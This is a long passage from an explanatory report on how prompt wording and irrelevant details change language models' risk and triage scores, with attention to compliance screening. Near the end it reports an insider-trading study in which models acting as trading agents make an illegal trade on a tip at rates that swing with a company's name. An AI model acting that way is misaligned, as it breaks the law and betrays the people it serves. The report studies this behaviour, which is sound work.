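Subtracting the repeat rate can hide a wording effect, as Bellibatlu and colleagues explain, because a model that often contradicts itself on identical prompts has less agreement left to lose when the wording changes. When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly to rate summaries from 1 to 5, it agreed with itself on 99.8% of repeats and 79.2% of rewordings, a loss of 20.6 points. They then ran the same model inside agent software that sent the summaries in batches of fifty, and agreement fell to 68.4% on repeats and 56.0% on rewordings.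 The loss shrank to 12.4 points even though the ratings had become less stable.

A firm should therefore report both rates and test the complete tool, with the software and settings its staff use. It should also count the replies from which the tool cannot extract a score. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of replies, including answers such as "possibly". In a risk test, such replies may come mainly from borderline files or from one wording, and dropping them could hide the effect the firm is looking for. The firm should also do the runs in random order, so that if the supplier updates the model halfway through, the update affects all wordings about equally.

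### Comparing the scores

The firm compares each file's scores across wordings and reports the mean shift and the flip rate. The mean shift shows the direction of the change, but opposite changes cancel out. If a rewording adds 5 points to half the vendors' scores and takes 5 from the rest, the mean shift is zero. The flip rate counts only changed decisions, so with a cutoff of 70, a vendor that moves from 50 to 68 counts as stable and one that moves from 69 to 70 counts as a flip.

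Testers also define the flip rate in two ways. The main measure in *PSF-Med* counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer. A second measure is the share of all pairs of wordings that produce different answers. The first measure tends to rise as testers add wordings, so a firm that uses it should state how many it tried.

Both figures need a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which files were sampled. If 24 of 200 randomly chosen files flip, the rate is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 7.5% to 16.5%. For more complex measures, the firm can use the bootstrap. A program draws 200 files at random from the 200, allowing the same file to come up more than once, and recalculates the measure. It does this at least 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. It must draw whole files with all their scores, because the 25 scores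 for one vendor are not independent. The interval does not include the uncertainty about other wordings the firm might have used.

To test whether one particular phrase matters, such as the buyer's "by Friday", a firm needs a neutral rewording as a baseline. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer flipped in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. The researchers recommend a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the phrase under test. With baselines like this, only 5 of 120 tests in an earlier study of medical decisions remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, and it did find gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

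### Separating wording from chance

A fuller analysis splits the variance of the scores into four parts:

total variance = case + wording + case-by-wording + repeat

The case variance reflects differences between vendors, which the tool is supposed to measure. The wording variance reflects prompts that make all vendors look riskier or safer. The case-by-wording variance arises when a prompt raises some vendors' scores relative to others. The repeat variance reflects chance. Psychologists developed this kind of analysis, called generalizability theory, for human raters, and Kishore and Messing both apply it to language models. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a simpler split into item, prompt and run, which does not distinguish prompts that shift every score from prompts that reorder the cases.

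Suppose the manufacturer runs 200 randomly chosen vendor files under five wordings, five times each, which makes 5,000 runs. The numbers are invented.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 144 | 80% |
| Wording | 9 | 5% |
| Case-by-wording | 16 | 9% |
| Repeat | 11 | 6% |
| Total | 180 | 100% |

To get these figures, the firm first calculates the variance among the five repeats of each file under each wording, which averages 11. It then averages each set of five and removes the overall effects of file and wording. The remaining variance is 18.2, of which 11/5 = 2.2 is chance variation that the averaging did not remove, so the case-by-wording variance is 16. Similar subtractions give the other two figures, and standard statistical software does all of this in one step.

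Chance looks like a minor problem here, and so does wording, since 80% of the variance reflects real differences between files. But a vendor close to the threshold is exposed to all the other sources. Take a vendor whose true average, over all acceptable wordings and many runs, is 68. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation SD, the chance of reaching 70 is

P(score ≥ 70) = 1 − Φ((70 − 68) / SD)

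where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| How the firm obtains the score | Error variance | SD | Chance of reaching 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 9 + 16 + 11 = 36 | 6.0 | 37% |
| One randomly chosen wording, average of five repeats | 9 + 16 + 11/5 = 27.2 | 5.2 | 35% |
| One randomly chosen wording, no random variation at all | 9 + 16 = 25 | 5.0 | 34% |
| Five wordings, one run each, averaged | 36/5 = 7.2 | 2.7 | 23% |

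The second and fourth rows both use five runs, but repeating one wording lowers the chance by only 2 points, while spreading the runs over five wordings lowers it by 14. Repetition averages out only the 11 that comes from variation between runs. Setting the temperature to zero would at best remove the same 11 and leave the 25 that comes from wording. The 34% in the third row means that about a third of the acceptable wordings would send this vendor to enhanced review, and rerunning a single wording cannot reveal that another would change the result.

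For this vendor, the scores from two runs with the same wording fall on opposite sides of 70 about 24% of the time, rising to about 47% when the wordings differ. If the tool is run once under each of five wordings, at least one decision differs from the others 89% of the time. The 47% and 89% figures describe the same tool and vendor under the two definitions of a flip.

Kishore's tutorial, which also uses simulated data, shows that repeated runs can make a score look more reliable than it is. Repeated runs of one prompt and model had a median agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as sources of error. Averaging five repeats raised it to 0.78, while averaging four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

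The split may be very different in real tools. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall result, while the choice of models to judge the answers contributed 43.8%. A firm can learn which source matters in its own tool only by measuring the variance from each.

### A borrower test with a known answer

Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, compare the whole distribution of answers. The tester runs one prompt many times, each time in a new session, groups the replies that mean the same thing and records the share of each. The tester then changes the prompt and measures how far the shares have moved. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

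D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i under the two prompts. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For "Rate this vendor's risk" with and without "and flag any concerns", the invented probabilities in the previous section give D = ½ × (0.03 + 0.10 + 0.07 + 0.13 + 0.07) = 0.20. D also detects changes that don't affect the average, such as when scores that were all 3 become an equal mix of 1s and 5s.

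The researchers' test borrower earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 a year on debts and had missed no payments. The prompt included the classification rules, under which debt payments between 30% and 50% of income meant medium risk. The borrower's payments were 40% of income, so the right answer was "Medium". The researchers asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the rating in five ways, 100 times each at temperatures of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0. The facts and rules never changed, but the answers depended strongly on how the question was asked. Every wrong answer was "High". Telling the model to review the ratio was not enough to correct this, and in some cases such changes to the prompt made the results worse.

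One of the questions asked for the classification first and the explanation on the next line. In some replies, the model answered "High", worked out the 40% and then changed its answer to "Medium". Those replies are errors if the tester counts the first label, but this wording was right every time if the tester counts the final answer. A lender whose software extracts the first label would act on the wrong one, which is another reason to test with the same extraction rule that the live system uses.

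The experiment tested only one borrower and one model, so the results do not show how common such errors are. The five questions also differ in how much the model may write before it answers, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the phrasing. Its main advantage over most tests of risk scores is that the rules determine the correct answer, so the researchers could identify which wordings caused errors.

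### When the design of the test creates the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined audits for racial and gender bias. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking aid requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models to test whether the same reversal occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage. The applications they compared differed only in the applicant's name. The reversal did not appear, and none of 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic effect after correction for multiple testing.

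The audit's design did affect the results. In the rankings, being listed first raised a candidate's standing by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, although the difference was within the margin of error. When four candidates had the same file under different names, the models ranked them equally every time, so that version of the audit could not have revealed a preference. The paper's title overstates the case somewhat, since switching from ratings to rankings did not change the verdict in any of the three fields. In other work the researchers cite, including *BiAxisBias*, framing alone changed the size of the measured bias.

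Their check on wording nearly produced a false finding that a reworded instruction had introduced racial bias, because the schedule for this part of the study had given Black and White names different sets of applications. Under the reworded instruction, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43, a gap that was absent from the main test. Those same applications averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original instruction. When the researchers compared the groups on shared applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01. A firm that tries one wording on January's vendors and another on February's could likewise mistake a difference between the vendors for an effect of the wording.

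Two of their safeguards would suit a compliance test. One was to plant artificial disparities in the data and see whether their method found them. It recovered 0.48 of a planted disparity of 0.50, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.05 or 0.10. The manufacturer could similarly add 3 points to every score under one wording and check that its analysis detects the change.

They also decided in advance what size of effect they wanted to rule out, and counted it as ruled out only if the whole confidence interval lay within that limit. With a limit of 2 points, a mean shift of 1 point passes if the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6, but fails if it runs from −1 to 3, even though that interval includes zero. If including zero were enough to pass, a firm could pass any tool by testing too few files.

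### Why agreement does not show that the score is correct

A tool can give the same wrong score under every wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure only whether verdicts match, so a model that gets every item wrong in the same way under every wording scores a perfect 1.0. Averaging over wordings does not correct this kind of error. In the worked example, the vendor's true average of 68 is only the score that more wordings and runs would converge on, and experienced analysts might agree that the vendor deserves a 50.

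Kishore built such an error into simulated data by making the models, but not the human raters, reward longer answers. The average score across four prompts and three models was highly reliable and agreed with the human raters at least as well as they agreed with one another. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between model and human scores with answer length. A tool that scores vendors might similarly rate longer files as riskier because they contain more text that could look alarming. Every wording would share the error, so it would appear in the variance split as a real difference between vendors.

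The firm therefore also needs reference cases that its analysts have scored without seeing the tool's result. It can then check whether the tool's errors correlate with features that should not matter, such as file length or the language of the documents.

### What a test costs

The hypothetical test needs 200 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 runs. At an assumed 5 cents per run, it would cost $250, probably less than paying compliance officers to compare prompts and agree on reference scores. Long case files or models that reason at length could raise the price many times over.

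Five repeats are more than this test needs. Two repeats of each of the 1,000 combinations of file and wording would be enough to estimate the repeat variance to within about 9%. The wording variance is much less certain because it is estimated from only five wordings. The estimate is 9, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 75. Ten wordings with two repeats would narrow that interval to between 4 and 30 and take 4,000 runs, a fifth fewer. People would need time to write and approve the five extra wordings.

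Messing recommends a small pilot to find the main sources of variance before paying for a full test. On the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judging models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three models and eight repeats, cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the standard error by only another 5%.

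The right number of runs also depends on how rare the error is. Garcia-Lorite and Merino found no universal sample size. When they increased the runs of a music question from 50 to 300, one version of the question still produced the same two answers, while another went from 7 different answers to 11. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. If that answer would clear a sanctioned vendor, the firm should spend more of its budget on repeats than the variance split alone suggests. It will also have to repeat the test when the model or the prompt changes.

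## Experiments on risk scores

In several recent experiments, researchers asked models to score or sort cases while changing something that should not affect the result. Some researchers changed only the wording, some added irrelevant facts, and some did both. The difference matters because a firm can set the wording of its own prompt template but has little control over what vendors and databases put into a case file.

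### Investment figures stated as good or bad news

The experiment closest to everyday business use is in *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from CFA Institute, the professional body that certifies investment analysts. James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi gave nine OpenAI models 900 prompts each (8,100 in all) about ten hypothetical investment situations, including credit defaults, concentration risk, stress testing and portfolio performance. The models evaluated the same financial information, presented positively in one version and negatively in another.

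In one of the situations, the researchers described the same annual client figures as either 77% retention or 23% churn (the share of clients who leave), according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026). Retention and churn always add up to 100%, so only the wording differed.

According to CFA Institute's summary of the study, framing had its strongest and most consistent effects on client retention and on drawdown, which is how far an investment falls from its peak. The summary does not include effect sizes. The best available guide to their size is a study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the loss wording added 0.285 points on a five-point scale, but that study used different scenarios.

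The large number of prompts makes the result look more general than it is. If Tait and Pisaneschi divided the prompts evenly, each model received 90 per situation, enough to average out much of the random variation. But they tested only ten situations, and the effect was clearly stronger in some than in others, so its strength in another situation is hard to predict.

### What reduced the framing effect

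Tait and Pisaneschi compared three remedies for framing bias. Explaining the bias in the prompt made little difference. Having a person rewrite the prompt to present both the positive and the negative side reduced the effect most. Having a separate model check the prompt for bias and restructure it worked in most of the tested settings and is faster than employing a person. EconoTimes adds that the separate model's results varied with the situation and the reasoning level, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

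It is not surprising that the manual rewrite worked. The customs broker's file described the same shipments as either 94% cleared without a query or 6% queried. Once a person has put both figures in both versions, the prompts are almost the same, so the scores should be similar. The model is still as sensitive to framing as before, but the rewrite may be good enough for a firm, and software could calculate the missing figure when the framing involves percentages.

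Other facts have no such counterpart. No charges followed the newspaper report about the broker's former director, but someone has to know this and decide to include it in the prompt. A model that restructures prompts would have to find that fact in the file, and might invent a reassuring one where none exists. CFA Institute advises firms to verify a screening model's judgements and not to treat the model as infallible.

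The study calls the manual rewrite "human-in-the-loop", which can mislead readers. In compliance work the phrase usually means that a person reviews the model's output before the firm acts on it. In this experiment the person changed the input, and the study did not test whether a reviewer would notice or correct a skewed score under any of the three remedies. In its summary, the institute calls human oversight the most effective safeguard, but it bases that claim on the rewriting result. Its recommendation that people review consequential decisions is sensible, but the study does not show that a firm's analysts will catch bad scores.

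The experiment used hypothetical situations and did not measure portfolio performance, so it cannot show whether balanced prompts made the scores more accurate or only more similar.

All nine models came from OpenAI, but Zhang and colleagues also found a framing effect in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (2026) reports that AI models were much more likely to recommend an investment when the researchers framed it positively. Telling the models that a stock had traded at $50 a year earlier also influenced their valuations, even though they had all the information they needed to value it without that price. Newer versions were less prone to both biases but showed a much stronger aversion to losses, so a firm that upgrades its model may replace one bias with another.

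### Irrelevant facts in a psychiatric risk score

*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) studies scores for the risk that a patient will need to go to hospital. The researchers changed both the facts and the wording. They used 50 synthetic patients, each described by 15 relevant features such as age, diagnosis, sleep and a depression rating. They then added up to 50 features of little or no medical relevance, five at a time, including eye color, pet preference and whether the patient likes chocolate. This gave 11 versions of each patient.

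Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini) scored every version five times under each of four prompts, 44,000 runs in total. The neutral prompt asked only for a numerical risk score. The logical prompt asked for formal causal reasoning, the human impact prompt stressed personal consequences and vulnerability, and the clinical judgment prompt told the model to act as an expert.

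The researchers measured instability as the size of the change from the patient's original score:

Δ = |average score with added features − average score with the original 15|

Because Δ ignores the sign, it does not show whether the irrelevant features made patients look riskier or safer. Chance alone also pushes it above zero. If repeat runs of the same prompt had a standard deviation of 4 points, two averages of five runs would typically differ by about 2 points even if the extra features had no influence. This complicates one of the main findings, that the first five irrelevant features caused the largest jump in every model. Δ starts at exactly zero, so some jump at the first step was inevitable.

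The test of whether Δ keeps growing between 5 and 50 added features is more informative. The table gives its p-values. A small p-value means that growth this steep would be unlikely if the number of irrelevant features made no difference.

| Model | Neutral | Logical | Human impact | Clinical judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | <0.001 | 0.001 | 0.183 | 0.002 |
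| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <0.001 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.057 | 0.673 | 0.005 | 0.954 |

Ten of the 16 p-values are below the usual limit of 0.05, and eight are below the limit of about 0.004 that the researchers set to allow for multiple tests. The evidence of an increase is good for GPT-4o mini and Llama, mixed for Claude and weak for Gemini. The paper's abstract goes further and reports a significant increase across all models and prompts. The planned test was only for increases, so Claude's value of 0.999 under the logical prompt suggests that its scores moved back towards the original as irrelevant features were added.

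A p-value measures the strength of the evidence that scores changed, but a firm with a threshold at 70 also needs to know whether they changed by 1 point or 10. Panda and colleagues chart the average shifts but tabulate only the p-values. They report that when the first features were added, some patients' scores from Claude moved dramatically and others much less, so an average would be a poor guide to the change in any one patient's score.

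The wording of the prompt changed how much the irrelevant features affected the scores. Instability was highest on average under the logical prompt and lowest under the clinical one. Panda and colleagues suggest that the logical prompt was less stable because it required the model to put a number on every feature. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the clinical prompt also required the impacts of the features to add up exactly. The prompts differed in role, tone and instructions all at once. The human impact prompt also included an instruction to emphasize vulnerability, which arguably makes it a different task. The researchers compared each prompt only with its own starting score, so Δ does not show whether two prompts gave different scores to a patient with the original 15 features.

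In their explanations, the models in the audit took 0.2 off the risk for donating blood, as a sign of "engagement in health-promoting activities", and 0.5 for being bilingual. They added 0.5 for having a driver's license, which they described as a potential barrier to care, although a license normally makes it easier to reach a doctor. Some of these amounts were as large as those for age or even the current diagnosis, and their size and direction varied between patients. The researchers acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what determined the score. Still, a vendor questionnaire contains many similar details. If the customs broker mentions its recycling policy and its gifts to a local school, a model that has to account for every answer may lower the score for them.

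A psychiatrist might well want to know about some of the added features, such as exercise and relationship status, so part of the change in scores could be reasonable. Because the patients were invented, nobody can check the scores against later outcomes.

### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT (2025) altered just over 200 cases in nine ways, mostly by changing wording and format. Some cases were cancer patients' records generated by GPT-4, and the rest were health questions from Reddit. In one record, a patient asks whether a new rash is a side effect of treatment. The "colorful" version begins "Oh god, I've developed a rash", and the "uncertain" version begins "I think I've developed a rash". Five other versions had typing errors in 3% of the characters, stray spaces, exclamation marks in place of full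 stops, only capital letters, or only lower-case letters. The last two swapped or removed the patient's gender, a fact that should not have affected the advice because the researchers had left out conditions tied to one sex.

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med each wrote advice for every version three times. Another run of the smaller Llama model then extracted three yes-or-no answers on whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or receive a resource such as a lab test. These are triage decisions, not numerical scores, but they come from a similar judgement of how serious a case is. The researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred by chance, a control that many other studies lack.

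The table shows the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points above the rate for repeat runs.

| Change to the message | Any change of answer | Change to managing at home | Wrong change to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
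| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column can exceed the one before it because it covers only cases for which the researchers had a clinician's answer. The paper gives averages of 7.3, 4.6 and 4.1 points over all nine alterations. Answers about clinic visits and resources changed less, by about 3 points each on average.

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but that figure counts changes in either direction. With typing errors, answers changed 7.0 points more often than in repeat runs, while changes towards managing at home rose by 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the other changes must have been towards more care. Even the 4.6-point average overstates the net movement, because it leaves out patients whose advice moved the other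 way.

This also explains how overall accuracy on these messages could stay about the same, as Gourabathina and colleagues report, while dangerous errors became more common. If a model wrongly sends one patient home and correctly calls another in, its accuracy is unchanged, but the first patient may be seriously ill. In compliance, too, clearing a sanctioned vendor is far worse than reviewing a harmless one. A firm testing its tool should count the two kinds of error separately.

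A doctor could perhaps defend the changes produced by hesitant language, since it might suggest a milder symptom. Dramatic language is harder to explain this way because it would more naturally suggest a worse symptom, yet it produced the most changes towards staying at home. It also made the messages 10 to 15% longer, which may have contributed. Lower-case letters carry no medical information, but they increased changes towards staying at home by about as much as swapping the patient's gender did.

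Swapping gender changed answers 7.8 points more often than repetition did, compared with 7.0 points for typing errors and 6.8 for exclamation marks. Most of the apparent effect of gender may therefore be a general reaction to altered text, as in the work of Yang and colleagues on medical exam questions. The separate comparison of male and female patients is stronger evidence of unequal treatment. After the researchers inserted stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

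In a further test, the models had to name the disease in 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions. Altering the text lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average. The average drop was 7.5 points when the model read a written case and 7.6 when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns, so the figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. The larger losses are more likely due to the change of task, from giving advice to naming a disease.

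A language model wrote the colorful, uncertain and gender-altered versions of the messages. The researchers checked these versions and the extracted answers by hand, but real patients may write differently. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are also several generations old, so the percentages come from models that few firms would now choose for a new tool.

### Whether people react to the same changes

A tool whose risk scores change with typing errors might still be an improvement if analysts' scores change even more. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students on altered cases. Three students read each of 800 texts, and none saw two versions of the same case. The paper concluded that the models were more sensitive than the students to changes in gender and style, but less sensitive to changes in format. When the students read a summary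 or a doctor-patient dialogue that a model had written from the original case, they recommended more self-management and fewer resources.

The conclusion about style is weaker than it appears because of how the researchers measured stability. They used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one, but also depends on how much the answers vary. A model whose answer on self-management was "no" for every patient under every wording would be perfectly stable but have zero mutual information. The models' answers in the study were almost always "no", while the students recommended self-management about 37 percentage points more often. Some of the students' apparent stability may therefore reflect only their more frequent "yes" answers. However, different students read the different versions, and their agreement with one another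 was modest, which would have made them look less stable than they were.

The finding on summaries matters for compliance teams because an analyst who checks a vendor's score often reads a summary that the same tool produced, and that summary may already have changed the analyst's view of the file.

### How close these studies come to compliance files

None of these experiments used real vendor dossiers or money-laundering alerts. *When Minor Variations in Prompts Lead to Problematic Outputs* (National Law Review, 2025) nevertheless applies the MIT results to compliance, warning that the same brittleness may lead to inaccurate or incomplete legal and compliance recommendations. This is plausible because firms use the same general-purpose models, but the article includes no compliance test. It also says the original MIT study showed that clinicians were unaffected by the changes in style,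 which that study did not test.

In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues had models including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama rate how much investment risk a client would accept, which an adviser must assess before recommending a product. The distribution of scores varied significantly when the researchers changed the client's country or gender. These are changes to the facts rather than the wording of the prompt, and whether a fact is irrelevant depends on the purpose of the score. A client's country should not determine their score for risk appetite, but it is a standard criterion in a money-laundering check.

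*Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on detecting financial misinformation in English, Chinese, Greek and Bengali. The claim stayed the same while the surrounding scenario changed, for example by assigning a role with a particular ethnicity or religious belief. Both commercial and open models showed pronounced biases. The scenarios added facts as well as words, so the result is evidence of sensitivity to a prompt's background information more than to its phrasing.

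The borrower case in Garcia-Lorite and Merino's study and an experiment on mortgage underwriting are even closer to a lender's work. The marketing messages that Kapetanovic and colleagues used had real compliance labels, but such messages are short, while a vendor dossier can run to dozens of pages from contradictory sources. In a long file, a reworded sentence is a smaller share of the prompt and may have less influence. There is also room for many more irrelevant facts.

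Confidentiality is a likely reason for the gap. Vendor files contain commercial secrets, and many countries forbid banks from disclosing that they have reported a client. A firm can test its tool on its own files, but it has good reason to keep the results private, since they could show vendors how to word their answers to get a lower score.

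## How large the effect is, and whether newer models show less of it

Published estimates of prompt sensitivity vary widely. In some experiments, a trivial change to the prompt makes a model do something in most runs that it never did under another wording. Other researchers argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from chance, crude scoring, or weak older models. Putting the results on the same scale removes much, but not all, of the difference.

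### When the scoring creates the sensitivity

The best-known report of large swings is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr, 2024), which changed only the separators, spacing, capitalization and list styles in prompts for classification tasks. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That model dates from 2023, so the figure is a poor guide to current models, but the finding made prompt format a standard concern.

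*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument that such results are an artefact of how researchers mark the answers. For multiple-choice questions, marking software often compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable one as the answer, without letting the model write anything. If a template leads the model to open with a phrase such as "The correct option is", the option probabilities at the start of its response may be a poor guide to which option it would have named.

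The researchers gave seven models the same questions under 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% when software compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and a second language model checked it against the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method. That must be a misprint, because 12 results with so small a standard deviation cannot lie that far apart.)

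Rigid matching seems to be the main cause of the instability. On mathematics problems, software that could recognise equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as those of the language model judge. The judge can also add some instability. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when Gemini marked its own answers, but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked them.

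A marking error that would only misrepresent the model in a benchmark produces a wrong decision in a scoring tool. If one prompt wording makes the model write "between 65 and 75" more often, the extraction program will apply its fallback rule to more vendors, and some will go to a different queue even though the model's assessment has not changed. A firm can fix this more easily than it can fix the model, but until it does, the prompt's wording will still affect decisions about vendors.

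Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this was true of only 52%. More than a quarter of all the questions were therefore right under some templates and wrong under others, but these changes largely cancelled out, so average accuracy barely moved. The researchers take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. That is fair for average accuracy, but not for vendor assessments, because each vendor receives a single answer.

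### How much of the change is chance

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, compared the effect of wording with that of chance. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 statements expressing social stereotypes, using five versions of the question, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" The models had to answer yes or no, at temperature zero. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

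An answer has more chances to change across five wordings than across three repeat runs, so the researchers also compared three wordings with three repeat runs. On 320 of the combinations, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases on average with three different wordings, and in 6.3% with three identical prompts. More than half of the apparent wording effect would therefore have shown up without any rewording.

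The remaining 4.25 points are uncertain. Their 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 7.5 if each combination is treated as independent. But answers from the same model are correlated, and when Gan and colleagues allowed for this, the interval widened to between −0.5 and 9.0. The difference also varied between models, from −8 to +15 points, so for at least one model, repeating the same prompt changed more answers than rewording it did.

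The number of wordings also explains why the 17.1% here and the 27% of questions that changed in Hua and colleagues' human check look so large. A firm that switches from one prompt to another needs to know how often two wordings disagree. In Gan and colleagues' data, two wordings disagreed 7.0% of the time, and two identical runs 4.2%. Hua and colleagues report agreement between templates as Fleiss' kappa, κ, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. From it one can work out an upper limit on D, the share of cases in which two templates disagree:

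D = (1 − κ) × E ≤ (1 − 0.81) × 0.5 ≈ 9%

E is the disagreement expected by chance, which cannot exceed 50% when an answer is either right or wrong. So the two studies are compatible with similar rates of disagreement between two prompts, even though they seem to support opposite sides.

They differ more in how much the averages moved. The share of statements that a model agreed with varied by between 5 and 14 points across the five wordings. At the measured repeat rate, chance would give each run of 200 statements a standard deviation of about 1 point, and five such runs would typically span only 2.4 points, so some wordings must have pushed answers in a consistent direction. One likely reason for the difference is that Hua and colleagues' questions have correct answers, which keep the average steady, while contestable statements do not. Rating a vendor is more like judging a contestable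 statement, so steady accuracy on exam questions is weak evidence that risk scores will be steady too.

Larger changes to the prompt had larger effects. Gan and colleagues also used 360 templates to vary the task, the model's assigned role, the tone and whose view the statement expressed. An audit of 200 answers from a single template missed the average over all templates by 10.6 points, compared with 1.9 points when the 200 answers were spread at random over the templates. Many of these prompts differ in more than wording, since answering as a military officer is a different task from giving one's own view.

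### Two tests that changed names

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard et al., 2026) found that changing the user's name in the prompt had almost no effect on models' financial choices. The researchers asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and calculated the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. To test robustness, they added a line with the user's name, testing 36 names on six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the interest rates. The name explained 0.31%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.73).

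A share of variance can be small just because the models differ a lot. In the main experiment, the best-fitting rates for these six models ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. If the spread in the name test was similar, everything other than the choice of model had a standard deviation of roughly a third of a percentage point, which is also small in absolute terms. The test shows that adding a name doesn't matter much, but the question stayed the same, so it provides little evidence about paraphrases, reordered scales or leading questions.

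Changing a company's name had a far larger effect in an insider-trading scenario from *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2024). The model acts as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. A follow-up experiment tested seven models on the original text and 36 altered versions, running each version 300 times per model. Three of the models never made the illegal trade under some versions but made it in 70 to 88% of runs under others. Llama 3.3 70B made it in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and in 88.3% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs per version, chance would seldom move the rate by more than a few percentage points.

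Changes to the wording had the largest effects, but some of them also altered the facts. In the original, the tipster has heard from "a reliable source" that the stock "will skyrocket". In one rewrite, the announcement is due the next day and the stock "should jump significantly". A trader could reasonably treat these as different tips, but a change to the employer's name gives no similar reason to act differently.

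Both experiments changed names, so the type of change alone can't explain the conflicting results. Differences in measurement probably explain part of the conflict. Fish and colleagues calculated an interest rate for each name from at least 400 choices, half of them with the options in reverse order. A name could change the model's choice for the few sums that were nearly a toss-up without changing the overall rate much. The trading scenario has only one decision, and for some models that decision was close to a toss-up throughout.

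The same proportional change in odds moves a probability much more when it starts near 50% than when it starts near 0% or 100%. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). Renaming the employer raised Llama's odds of making the illegal trade from 0.43/0.57 ≈ 0.75 to 0.883/0.117 ≈ 7.5, a tenfold increase. After the same tenfold increase, a model that had made the trade once in 10,000 runs would make it about once in 1,000, and 300 runs would most likely include no illegal trades.

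GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B refused to make the trade under every version of the prompt. This is reassuring about insider trading, but it doesn't rule out that wording influences these models, because the trade wasn't a close decision for them. Their decisions about a borderline vendor might change with the wording as easily as Llama's did here.

### Whether newer models are steadier

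The evidence is mixed on whether prompt sensitivity is mainly a problem in older models, in which case firms could solve it by upgrading. Much of that evidence concerns consistency in general.

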